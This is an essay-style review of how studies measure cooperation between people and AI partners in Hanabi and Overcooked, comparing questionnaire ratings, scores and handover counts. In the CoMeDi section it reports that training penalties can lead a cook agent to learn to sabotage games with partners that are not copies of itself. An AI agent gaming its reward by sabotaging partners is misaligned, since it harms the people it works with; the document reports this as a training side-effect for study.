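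A third study by the same researchers could have helped to distinguish these explanations. They asked 133 electric car drivers to rate Tesla's trip planner, but only on the cooperativity scale. They left out the teaming scale because they regard noticeable agency as a precondition for a sense of being a team, and the planner shows none. If drivers who were happy with their route had agreed that "The planner and I were a team", this would have suggested that the statement measures satisfaction. The Hanabi study doesn't test the precondition either, because it didn't separately measure how much agency players saw in their partners.

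### Measures that do not depend on a questionnaire

Attig and colleagues propose checking the scales against performance, error rates and indirect behavioural measures of how people experience cooperation. One suggestion is to count how often players spontaneously say "we" when they describe a game. A single "we" is weak evidence, because a Hanabi team shares one score and "we lost" is an accurate report. Comparing how often the same player says "we" about Piers and about Rainbow would be more informative, since the rules are identical for both. Players might say "we ran out of hints" about one partner and "it threw away my 5" about the other.

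A second proposal is to record how often people follow or override an AI's suggestions. In Hanabi, the closest equivalent is whether a player plays the cards the agent hints at. This measures reliance, which doesn't require any belief about the agent's intentions.

The third suggestion is to measure how closely the partners' actions fit together over time. Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth had already developed measures of cooperation based on information theory and applied them to rule-based Hanabi agents. These measures use only the moves, so a flattering self-image or a label can't distort them directly. But a pair may coordinate closely without feeling like a team, or the reverse, as the high ratings of the off-belief agents suggest.

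## What players say about their Overcooked partners

The first Overcooked studies with people, such as Carroll and colleagues' in 2019, judged AI partners mainly by the team's score. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that later researchers had mostly done the same and had examined players' opinions only superficially. They built an online platform where people play with different agents and rate each one, and described it as the first comprehensive procedure of its kind. However, at least one earlier study, *Coordination with Humans via Strategy Matching* (2022), had used a questionnaire to ask players whether their partner "perceived accurately what tasks I was trying to accomplish."

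In later studies, the agent with the highest score has usually received the best ratings too, so it is hard to tell whether players are judging the partner or the number of soups delivered.

### What the statements ask

Suppose an agent fetches a dish whenever a pot holds two onions. If it does this while a player is carrying the last onion to the pot, the player might well agree that the agent perceived what they were trying to do. That would be understanding attribution, even though the agent's rule takes no account of the player.

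Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked players whether the AI "followed my lead when making decisions." This wording makes the player the leader, so an agent that always gives way should score well, whereas Bratman's account of acting together requires each partner to respond to the other. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* used a similar statement, that the agent "adapted to me when making decisions," which doesn't make either partner the leader. *NestRL* (2026) added a purpose: "The agent adapted its behavior to coordinate with me." A player who agrees with this statement and takes it literally is saying that the agent changed what it did *in order to* work with them, which comes closer to attributing a joint intention.

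On the questionnaire in *Who is Helping Whom?*, players first say whether they tried to work with the partner, then whether the partner responded. The second question has no clear meaning for someone who never tried, so the first helps in interpreting the answers.

Two other common statements are less clearly about the partner's mind. A player can report that an agent "frequently got in my way" just from remembering collisions. "Human-like" could refer to many traits, including hesitation and clumsiness, although Sarkar and colleagues treat a higher rating for it as better.

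### A partner that always circles the kitchen the same way

Li and colleagues tested an agent called COLE. Their method keeps adding agents to a pool and gives each new one extra practice with the pool members that cooperate worst with the rest. In the study, 130 students each played ten one-minute games, one with COLE and one with a rival agent in each of the five standard kitchens. Each student had the same rival throughout, either a self-play agent or one of three agents trained with a population of partners (PBT, FCP and MEP). Players could identify their partner only by the colour of the chef's hat.

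After each game, players rated three statements from 1 to 7. Two of them, about good teamwork and understanding the agent's intentions, also appear in the Hanabi questionnaire by Siu and colleagues. The third was about whether the agent was helping the team succeed. The table compares the ratings with the scores.

| Kitchen | Score with people | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages | COLE highest | COLE highest on all three statements |
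| Cramped Room | COLE, MEP, FCP and PBT about equal | All similar except the self-play agent |
| Coordination Ring | MEP slightly ahead of COLE | MEP slightly ahead of COLE |

In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a small ring-shaped path, with the pots in one corner and everything else in the opposite corner. Li and colleagues reviewed the agents' movements and found that MEP always went counterclockwise, so players could easily fit their own route around it. COLE changed its route with the situation, which caused more conflicts.

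Li and colleagues conclude that MEP's predictability misled players into thinking that they understood it better and that it contributed more, when it was only following a fixed strategy that worked less well with other partners. This seems too harsh on the players. Someone who can tell where the agent will go next understands something about it. Teams also scored slightly more with MEP in this kitchen, so players had some reason to credit its contribution. They would have been wrong to think MEP was making room for them, but none of the three statements is about that.

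The result also shows how responsiveness can make an agent seem less cooperative. COLE adjusted its route and MEP did not. But when the agent and the player both adjust, the agent can end up in the player's way, and a player who has just bumped into it has little reason to see the adjustment as cooperative.

At the end, players compared their two partners. In the next table, values above 0.5 mean that players preferred COLE, and 1 is the strongest possible preference.

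| COLE compared with | Fluency | Preference | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PBT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The preference for COLE over MEP is modest. If Li and colleagues rescaled the seven-point answers evenly, 0.60 corresponds to 4.6, where 4 means no preference. Everyone also played the kitchens in the same order, finishing with Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. COLE did best in both, and players may have remembered those games most clearly.

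The understanding question is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues report it as "Which agent did you understand better?", but players saw "Which agent did you understand with?" on the screen. Some may have taken this to mean mutual understanding.

### A partner without memory that seemed to see ahead

Sarkar and colleagues wanted an agent that could cope with players' different habits. Their method, CoMeDi, develops one strategy after another for dividing the work, eight in all. It rewards each new strategy for working well with a copy of itself and penalises it for working well with the earlier ones.

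With the penalty alone, a cook can learn to sabotage games with partners that aren't copies of itself. For example, it can learn to put a plate in an odd place and stop working if its partner doesn't pick the plate up, since only a copy of itself would. CoMeDi discourages this by also training the cooks to continue games that mixed pairs have begun, where stopping work lowers their score. A single agent then learns from all eight strategies. It has no memory, so its moves depend only on the current state of the kitchen.

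The researchers recruited 25 people online to play with this agent and three others. One had trained by self-play. ADAP had learned from partners that varied in how they moved but not necessarily in how they divided the work. XP was CoMeDi without the protection against sabotage. Participants played two 40-second games with each agent in Cramped Room, then two in Coordination Ring, and rated eight statements after each pair of games. The table gives the average number of dishes served per game.

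| Partner | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| XP | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play agent | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Human expert | – | 3.25 |

In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi had the highest score and the best ratings on every statement. The human expert's score comes from a separate group of eight people, who played in person with someone trained to adapt to different styles. CoMeDi scored significantly higher than the expert (p = 0.045), even though this group had practised with all the agents before they met the expert. The players described the expert as "very good", but Sarkar and colleagues compare the expert with the agents only by score. Their results therefore don't show whether players would have rated a person higher on a statement such as "followed my lead".

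One player wrote that CoMeDi "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future." An agent without memory can give this impression if it has learned a suitable move for each situation a player is likely to create. The similarity between players' strategies may also have contributed. When the researchers matched moments from these games to the eight strategies, they found that 20 of the 25 players had mostly followed the same one. An agent could seem to follow those players' lead just by using that strategy.

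That can't be the whole explanation, because the common strategy was equivalent to ordinary self-play and the self-play agent scored lowest. No player kept to one strategy throughout, and CoMeDi probably coped better when players departed from the common one. Sarkar and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that CoMeDi learned to follow the human player. But players rated only whether it seemed to follow them. Comparing what the agent did after players changed their plans would be stronger evidence.

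Another player complained that "sometimes you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while." Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to CoMeDi's lack of memory. The comment resembles a complaint that one partner has dropped an arrangement without asking, which Gilbert thinks partners in a joint commitment are entitled to make. CoMeDi could not have kept to an arrangement, because it had no memory of what the two cooks had been doing.

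Players also described similar behaviour in opposite ways. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent waited for a player to fetch the plate and deliver the soup, and the player wrote, "This AI trusted me more than the others." Another comment called XP "more lazy" because it held a plate and waited for the player to cook. Sarkar and colleagues give a simpler explanation for some of the waiting they saw. An agent may stand holding an onion because its partner in training always fetched the plate, so it never learned what to do when its partner doesn't.

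### Scores and ratings in the 2026 studies

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent, CECP, had trained with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens, but never in these two. It still scored significantly higher than the other five, including MEP and CoMeDi, which had both done well in Coordination Ring in 2023. Players also rated CECP as more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. The researchers mention no advantage on the other four statements, which covered consistency, human-likeness, enjoyment and overall ability to coordinate.

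The rating for adaptability has some basis in how CECP works. The researchers could estimate from CECP's internal state whether its AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and CECP acted differently depending on the stage. In one situation, the upper pot held two onions, the right pot held one, and CECP was carrying another. With a well-trained partner, it usually put the onion in the nearby right pot, apparently relying on the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often went to the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

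When people played with CECP, the same method of estimating skill gave results that loosely matched the experience they reported. But the researchers used only AI partners to test how CECP's actions change, and they note that it represents a partner's general skill, not what that partner intends in detail. A player who said CECP had adapted to them may therefore have been right, but there is less support for the claim that it understood what they were trying to do.

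Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, recorded collisions as well as players' ratings. Their agent, SBC, trains partly with partners that lose points for coming close to certain situations, such as standing in a particular spot, so they have to find other ways to do the job. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each of five kitchens. SBC scored highest in every kitchen. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest rating for what the researchers call coordination fluency.

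These three results are less independent than they look. Dividing collisions by deliveries favours an agent that delivers more. Games averaged 1.2 deliveries with the self-play agent and 2.9 with SBC. If the cooks had collided six times per game with either agent, there would have been 5.0 collisions per delivery with the self-play agent and 2.1 with SBC. The average also includes Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks work in separate areas and can't collide. Collisions per minute in the three shared kitchens would better measure whether the agent kept out of the player's way.

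The fluency rating is one statement, "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team." It mainly evaluates the team, and players may have based it on the number of soups. Kang and colleagues also counted how often the games included passing and receiving ingredients. The table leaves out one of the seven agents because they give no counts for it. E3T was trained with partners that made some random moves, and GAMMA with partners produced by a generative model.

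| Agent | Deliveries per game | Passing | Receiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FCP | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MEP | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| E3T | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| SBC | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Kang and colleagues write that SBC showed much more cooperative behaviour, including passing and receiving. In the counts, SBC did receive most often, with MEP close behind, but FCP passed slightly more often than SBC. E3T delivered almost as often as SBC but received far less, so many deliveries don't necessarily mean the cooks relied on each other's help.

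Score and rating differ most clearly in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people played in Coordination Ring. Each person rated four agents, playing eight games in a row with each one before rating it. The new agent, also called CooT, chooses its moves using a record of its last five games with the current partner. Of the others, BC imitates agents trained to respond well to particular partners, and HSP was trained with partners that had hidden preferences, such as avoiding dishes.

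| Agent | Score | Collaboration | Adaptivity | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| BC | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT leads in every column, but the ranking of the other agents varies between columns. BC outscored HSP by about half a soup per game, yet players rated it lower for collaboration and adaptivity. BC also scored almost the same as MEP but was rated much lower for collaboration, 2.0 compared with 3.4. Players were evidently responding to something besides the score. They may have earned many of the points with BC by working around it, since one busy cook can do well alone in this kitchen. Counting the soups each partner delivered would help test this.

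The adaptivity ratings for CooT and MEP differ by only 0.2 points, even though CooT can draw on several complete games with the player and MEP has no such record. In tests with AI partners, CooT kept improving over about 15 games, so players may have stopped before the difference became obvious. Still, nine comments about CooT explicitly mentioned adaptation, more than for any other agent.

### How much a short game can tell a player

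A player has to do something differently and see how the partner responds to judge whether the partner adapts. Most of these games leave little time for that. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to give agents time to adapt and partly to make the results less random. *Beyond Partner Diversity* had people play with the same agent in three kitchens before rating it. The table shows how much play came before each questionnaire.

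| Study | Play before each questionnaire | AI partners per player |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Two 40-second games | 4 |
| Li and colleagues | One 60-second game | 2 |
| Kang and colleagues | One 60-second game | 7 |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | One 200-step game | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight games in a row | 4 |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | Three games of up to 400 steps, in different kitchens | 3 |
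| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | One four-minute game | 3 |

A 200-step game is about half as long as the one-minute games in the study by Li and colleagues, which lasted about 400 steps. Joint commitment is even harder to judge than adaptation in such a short game, because the cooks would first have to settle into a way of sharing the work, and then something would have to tempt one of them to abandon it.

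Having people play more before each questionnaire has a disadvantage if they play in different kitchens. MEP did better than COLE in only one of five kitchens, and a single rating for three kitchens would have hidden that. Asking about the same agent several times in each kitchen would avoid this problem, but people get tired, and participants in the study by Kang and colleagues already gave 35 ratings each.

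Most of the statements are also single items that stand for a whole concept. If a player rates fluency 3 out of 7, no second answer shows whether they meant the collisions, the pace or the division of labour. In Hanabi, Attig and colleagues could check whether players answered related statements consistently, which a single item doesn't allow. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used separate surveys for fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction, while *NestRL* combined a standard workload questionnaire with one statement on adapting and one on being proactive.

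Some studies also leave out the people who might have been most critical. Li and colleagues removed 18 of 148 questionnaires, some because they were incomplete and some because the player had given zero points for everything. Those zeros may have come from careless participants or from people who disliked the agents. Sarkar and colleagues warned participants that they might reject anyone who consistently failed to score, unless they were visibly trying. Such a warning discourages people from giving up on a bad partner, as some players did with Other-Play in Hanabi.

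The same problem affects research on partners driven by language models. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which 71 people took part in cooking with such an agent in real time. After reviewing recordings of the games, the researchers excluded three participants for missing data or passive behaviour. Excluding passive players is reasonable if the aim is to measure what the agent can achieve with a willing player. But some people may have become passive because of their partner, and leaving them out would make the agent look better.

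In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, players who agreed that they and their language-model partner were "working on the same goal" may have meant only that they shared a score. Asking whether the agent stuck to the player's plan when an easier task was available would reveal more.

Finally, these studies compare AI partners only with each other, and the researchers' own new agent usually gets the best ratings. CoMeDi was rated best in Coordination Ring in 2023, when it was compared with two weaker agents and a version of itself, but by 2026 players found CECP more adaptive. Neither result shows how close an agent comes to a human partner. Researchers could test this by hiding a human among the partners and having people rate them all on the same statements after the same 40 seconds. If the human scored no higher than CoMeDi on "followed my lead", the statement would probably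 measure smooth play more than a sense of being understood.

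## How much Overcooked partners rely on each other's actions

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Biswas, Palod and colleagues measured how much human players and AI agents relied on each other in Overcooked, using game logs of the objects players put down and agents picked up. In a kitchen where either cook could work alone, the agents left most of the objects people put out for them untouched, and the team's score barely reflected this. Players still tended to agree slightly that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together.

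*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes software for running multiplayer experiments and includes an Overcooked study in which people playing with an AI cook tended to deliver the soups and leave the onions to the agent. This division of work had no visible effect on the score, since the agent could do most of the task alone. Human pairs improved from game to game as they worked out how to share the kitchen. Counting who delivered each soup shows how the partners divided the work, but not whether either of them used what the other had done.

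### Counting actions that depend on a partner

Biswas and colleagues describe each moment of a game as a list of facts, such as "the counter is empty" or "the soup is ready". They describe each action *a* in the same terms, using a notation from research on automated planning called STRIPS:

- pre(a) is the set of facts that must be true before the action can happen.
- add(a) is the set of facts that the action makes true.
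- del(a) is the set of facts that the action makes false.

Two actions form an interdependence if different players perform them and the earlier one makes true something the later one requires. If player j acts at time t₀ and player i acts k steps later, the condition is

add(aⱼ at t₀) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at t₀ + k), with i ≠ j.

Player j is the giver and player i the receiver. A *constructive interdependence* must also be goal-reaching, meaning that the final state of the object involved is part of the team's goal. It must be non-looping too, meaning that the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver never had it in that state before.

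Suppose a player puts an onion on the counter in the middle of the kitchen, which adds the fact "onion on counter". A few steps later the agent picks the onion up, which requires an onion on the counter, so the two actions form an interdependence. The researchers count the interdependence as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup without going back and forth between the cooks. Two cooks who each fetch their own onions, fill their own pot and serve their own soup produce no interdependence, however many soups they deliver.

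Taken literally, the formula is too strict, because putting down an onion also empties the giver's hands, which the receiver's action does not require. The example works because it lists only the fact about the onion.

It is also unclear how the measure treats work that passes through a pot, because the paper's Overcooked example involves a counter and the paper does not discuss shared pots. When one cook adds the onions and the other serves the soup, the server relies on the first cook. If the researchers counted only objects passed over counters, they would miss this division of labour, which people favoured in the study with the AI cook.

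The ban on loops can exclude real help too. In a search-and-rescue version of the measure, a nurse hands over a medical kit to free their hands, starts treating a victim, then takes the kit back and uses it. This would count as a loop because the kit returns unchanged. The researchers avoid this by recording that the kit was "passed temporarily", which changes its state. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which differences between states matter.

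### Score and interdependence with human players

The researchers recruited 36 university students aged 18 to 31, five of whom took part in a pilot. Most (23) had never played Overcooked. Each participant practised with a scripted partner and then played 16 one-minute rounds, each with a different trained agent. The agents came from four training methods (FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE), all of which train agents mainly on the game score.

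Participants played in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, where either can. The table shows average results with people. The "per soup" columns show the average number of constructive interdependencies divided by the average number of soups, assuming the usual 20 points per soup.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Per soup | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Per soup |
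|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

In the Counter Circuit layout, score and constructive interdependence were only weakly correlated (r = 0.19). Teams with COLE delivered nearly four soups per round but completed only about two useful handovers. Teams with FCP delivered the fewest soups but had the most handovers per soup.

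In Forced Coordination the correlation was strong (r = 0.81), and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable guide to cooperation there. But the layout makes a strong correlation almost inevitable. Every soup needs three onions and a dish from the other side of the counter, which takes four handovers, and the averages come to almost exactly four per soup. The measure is therefore close to four times the number of deliveries. The higher numbers show only that no team could score there without handovers, not that the agents were more willing to cooperate.

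The difference between score and cooperation is clearest when agents play with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP teams both averaged 120 points, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP had 1.8. Both teams delivered the same number of soups, so the gap in interdependencies must come from how they worked.

Some of the paper's numbers may be unreliable. MEP's averages for constructive interdependence are the same to two decimal places in two tests, one with a copy of itself and one with a model of human play, even though the scores differ, so one pair of figures may be a copying error. The paper also describes the task as delivering three soups, but the best teams scored 120 points, which would be six soups at 20 points each.

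When agents played with people in Counter Circuit, non-constructive interdependencies outnumbered constructive ones for every agent except FCP. COLE averaged 6.3 non-constructive interdependencies and 1.9 constructive ones. Biswas and colleagues take this as a sign of misaligned or ineffective coordination. But rounds lasted only one minute, so some of these cases may have been good teamwork that the pair didn't have time to finish. If an agent puts a player's onion in a pot and the round ends before anyone serves the soup, the onion never reaches the goal.

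### How often the agents took up a handover

The researchers first tested whether the agents could recognise an obvious offer by pairing them with a scripted cook in Counter Circuit who only placed onions on the counter. The agent only had to pick them up, put them in a pot and serve the soup, a strategy that Carroll and colleagues had described in 2019. COLE ignored 89 per cent of the handovers and MEP ignored 76 per cent. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered no soup.

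COLE and MEP still averaged 36 and 43 points with this scripted cook. It never served anything, so the agents must have made the soups that earned those points largely with onions they had fetched themselves.

People had a similar experience. The next table shows the share of their handovers that the agents did not take up.

| Agent | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 70% | 38% |
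| MEP | 82% | 40% |
| HSP | 81% | 41% |
| FCP | 98% | 37% |

When a player puts an onion on the counter and the agent leaves it there, Biswas and colleagues describe this as a rejected attempt to cooperate, but the game log doesn't show what the player was trying to do. The researchers treat putting the onion down as the start of a possible interdependence because the partner could pick it up. But a player may put an onion down simply to free their hands for a dish, and an agent that leaves it there while both pots are full is not failing to cooperate. The study had no pairs of human players, so it can't show how many of these onions a human partner would also have left.

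The test with the scripted cook avoids some of these problems because that cook did nothing but steadily offer onions. The test's results make it likely that the agents really were bad at responding to handovers.

The researchers attribute this to how the agents learned. In a kitchen like Counter Circuit, several strategies work. Early in training, an agent that puts an onion on the counter gains nothing unless its partner already knows to pick it up, and the partner has no reason to learn this until onions appear there. An agent that fetches its own onions benefits whatever its partner does. Agents therefore tend to learn to work alone, even though passing onions would be faster.

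In a preliminary experiment, they changed the reward to

r = r_task + α · r_teaming,

where r_task is the reward for the task, r_teaming measures constructive interdependence, and α was 0.3. They trained FCP, MEP and HSP agents with and without the extra term for five million steps. With it, constructive interdependence rose steadily during training. Without it, it hardly changed. The task score was about the same either way.

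Biswas and colleagues see the unchanged score as good news, since the agents cooperated more without performing worse. But if the extra handovers had saved the cooks time, the score should have gone up. An agent rewarded for handovers may put down an onion it could just as easily have put in the pot, and the handover would still count as constructive if the partner used it. The researchers did not test these agents with people, who might find such a partner helpful or annoying.

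Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, report a similar result for teams of only AI agents. In their test environment, agents choose tasks in different places. If several agents choose the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. Penalising agents for these conflicts changed how they coordinated but had little effect on the team's reward.

All four agents in the human study came from methods published by 2023. CECP has since outscored two of them, FCP and MEP, when playing with people. But *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* compares the agents by score and ratings, so it does not show whether CECP picks up more of the onions that people put out. Kang and colleagues' counts of passing and receiving are more direct evidence, though they do not show what share of people's handovers an agent ignored.

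### What the players reported

After each round, participants rated six statements from 1 to 5. Two were about the team's performance, and the other four were about whether each partner had tried to work with the other and had responded to the other's attempts. In Counter Circuit, the average rating was 3.33 for "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" and 3.31 for "My partner attempted to work with me." Both averages were significantly above the neutral midpoint of 3 (p = 0.0027 and p = 0.0057).

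Judging by the logs, this looks like a mistake by the players, since the agents had ignored at least 70 per cent of their handovers. However, the ratings are only just above neutral. The tests also treat 169 ratings from at most 36 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Players may also have been thinking of things other than handovers. Someone who takes the left pot so that the agent can have the right one, or who steps aside to let it through, is trying to work with it. If the agent then uses the right pot or walks through the gap, the player can reasonably say that it responded. The researchers' measure would not record any of this. The averages also don't separate players who tried to cooperate from those who preferred to work alone, although the questionnaire asked about this.

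The comparison between kitchens fits the logs better. Among 24 players, ratings of the partner's responsiveness were higher in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit (p = 0.035), and the agents took up more handovers in Forced Coordination. Players may have noticed this difference. They may also have reasoned that both cooks must have contributed to any soup delivered in Forced Coordination, which is true no matter how slowly the agent responded.

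The researchers wanted to know whether rounds with more constructive interdependence also felt more like teamwork, but they reported only average ratings. They could answer this by comparing rounds in which the same person played the same kitchen and got the same score. If ratings rose with the share of handovers the agent took up, players would be responding to something the agent did. If not, a rating of responsiveness would probably reflect the player's general impression of the round more than the agent's behavior.

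### Relying on each other without a joint intention

Even a perfect count of handovers would not show that two cooks intended to act together. Suppose a player puts an onion down to pick up a dish and forgets about it. The agent, which would have taken an onion from anywhere, uses this one because it is nearest. If the soup reaches the serving area, the researchers would count a constructive interdependence, though neither cook did anything for the other. This fits John Searle's description of people who merely act side by side, whose actions are "individual acts that happen to converge on a common goal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*).

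A joint intention can also exist without any handovers. Two friends might agree that each will run one pot and help if the other falls behind. If neither falls behind, their actions are never interdependent during the game, yet they meet Bratman's conditions and have a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. *Cooperation*, a philosophical paper on shared intentions, argues that people can carry out an activity they jointly intend and still fail to act cooperatively. On this view, someone who deliberately buys a paint colour their partner has rejected may still share the intention to paint the house with them.

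Other measures would capture some of what the two friends do. Cardei and colleagues recommend considering four measures together, because any one alone can mislead: interference between partners, completion of shared tasks, division of labour and efficiency. Few collisions may mean the cooks are coordinating well or that one is standing still. The friends would show little interference and an even division of labour, but so would two strangers who happened to choose different pots.

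Counting handovers also ignores their timing. An agent that takes six onions in a row from the counter and then stops gets the same count as one that takes six at scattered moments, but only the first gives the player a pattern to rely on and could disappoint the player by stopping.

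## Experiments that change how the agent treats its partner

Agents trained by different methods differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what causes a gap in their ratings. In three experiments, researchers instead varied specific behaviors: whether the agent follows settings the player has chosen, whether it stays away from what the player is going for, and whether it values the player's points as well as its own.

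### Letting players choose the agent's job

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked agent with adjustable settings. Their method, behaviour shaping, adds three personal rewards to the reward that both cooks receive for a delivery. At each time step, the agent's reward is

r′ = r + ω₁d + ω₂o + ω₃p,

where r is the shared reward, which is 1 when either cook delivers a soup. The other terms depend only on what the agent itself does: d is 1 if it delivers a soup, o is 1 if it puts an onion in a pot, and p is 1 if it puts a soup in a dish. Otherwise they are 0.

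The training program draws new random values for the weights ω before every game, and the agent can see its own. Negative weights are penalties. For example, with a weight of 1 for delivering and −1 for onions, the agent earns 2 for delivering a soup itself and loses 1 for each onion it adds, so it learns to leave the pots to its partner. After training, a person can set each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage"). The random weights also give the agent practice with partners who favour different jobs.

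The first experiment tested whether this agent was a good partner when players knew nothing about the settings. McDonald and Gonzalez set all the weights to 0 and had 59 people play 45-second rounds with the new agent and with an ordinary self-play agent. Each person compared the two twice in each of the five standard kitchens. In four kitchens, teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups, and most players preferred it.

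The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook passes onions and dishes across a counter and the other does everything the weights cover. The person always played the supplier, so the agent needed practice with varied suppliers, but the weights hardly change how a supplier behaves. McDonald and Gonzalez add that suppliers learned less in training because their partners were sometimes discouraged from cooking or delivering. Since preferences followed the scores in every kitchen, this experiment can't show whether players cared about anything besides the number of soups.

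The second experiment separates the two. McDonald and Gonzalez had 116 people play with three versions of the same trained agent:

- With the *controllable* version, players chose the settings for onions and for delivering (which included filling dishes) before each round.
- With the *fixed* version, players could see the settings but not change them.
- With the *hidden* version, players did not see the settings.

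In each of two kitchens, players played three rounds with each version of the agent, then chose a partner for a tenth. They earned a bonus for every soup. After each round, they rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how many steps each factor added to the ratings, controlling for the kitchen and the agent's settings. The figures in the first two rows also control for the score.

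| | Predictable | Effective as a teammate | Enjoyable to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the settings, compared with hidden settings | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Choosing the settings, compared with hidden settings | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Each additional soup | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Players found the agent more predictable when they could see its settings, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Choosing the settings raised the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings slightly more than an extra soup did. Predictability therefore can't be the main reason players liked the controllable version.

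Players called the agent a more effective teammate when they had chosen its settings, even with the score and the settings themselves held constant. A player's judgment of the agent can thus depend on the player's own role in the team.

Players also rated how well the agent had followed its settings. Each additional point on this rating was associated with 0.57 more points of enjoyment when the settings were fixed and 0.73 when the player had chosen them. McDonald and Gonzalez conclude that a departure from the settings counts more against the agent when the player has specified them. This reaction doesn't require seeing the agent as a partner, since people can be just as annoyed with an oven that doesn't reach the temperature they set. It looks a little like the complaint Gilbert thinks partners in a joint commitment may make when one of them drops the plan, but the agent never agreed to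 anything, and the player could change its job before the next round without asking.

For the tenth round, most players chose the controllable version. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people give up points for predictability. However, players had tried at most three of the nine combinations of settings in each kitchen, so they could hardly have known which scored best. They may have chosen a clear division of labour because they expected it to score better.

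### Agents that keep out of the player's way

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025) compares five agents that differ in how they adapt to the player's actions. All five use the same planning program, so the researchers could add one kind of consideration at a time.

The player and the agent move around a circular field and catch targets that drift across it. Each target is worth up to 15 points, and low values are more common. The player clicks on a target, and their avatar steers towards it automatically. Coloured marks show which target each partner is chasing. Only one partner can catch each target, so the team wastes effort if both chase the same one. The field has either 5 or 15 targets at once, and conflicts are more likely with 5.

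The base agent, called Ignorant, considers every sequence of up to three catches and chooses the one worth the most points, giving later catches less weight if new targets are likely to appear before them. It does not know which target the player has clicked. It switches to a new plan only if that plan is worth at least 20 per cent more, because an agent that switched more readily seemed erratic to people in pilot tests.

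Mayer and colleagues analysed the answers of 287 people. Each played three-minute rounds with two of the agents, first at one target density and then at the other. The agents changed colour and name between the two halves so that players would judge them afresh. After each half, players rated both agents on eight statements and chose the one they preferred. The table shows how often players chose each agent over the other one they had played with.

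| Agent | What it does | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans for points without regard to the player's target | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids the player's target and any others the player will catch on the way | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the half of the field away from the player | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses after each catch for about as long as the player does | 50% | 54% |
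| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

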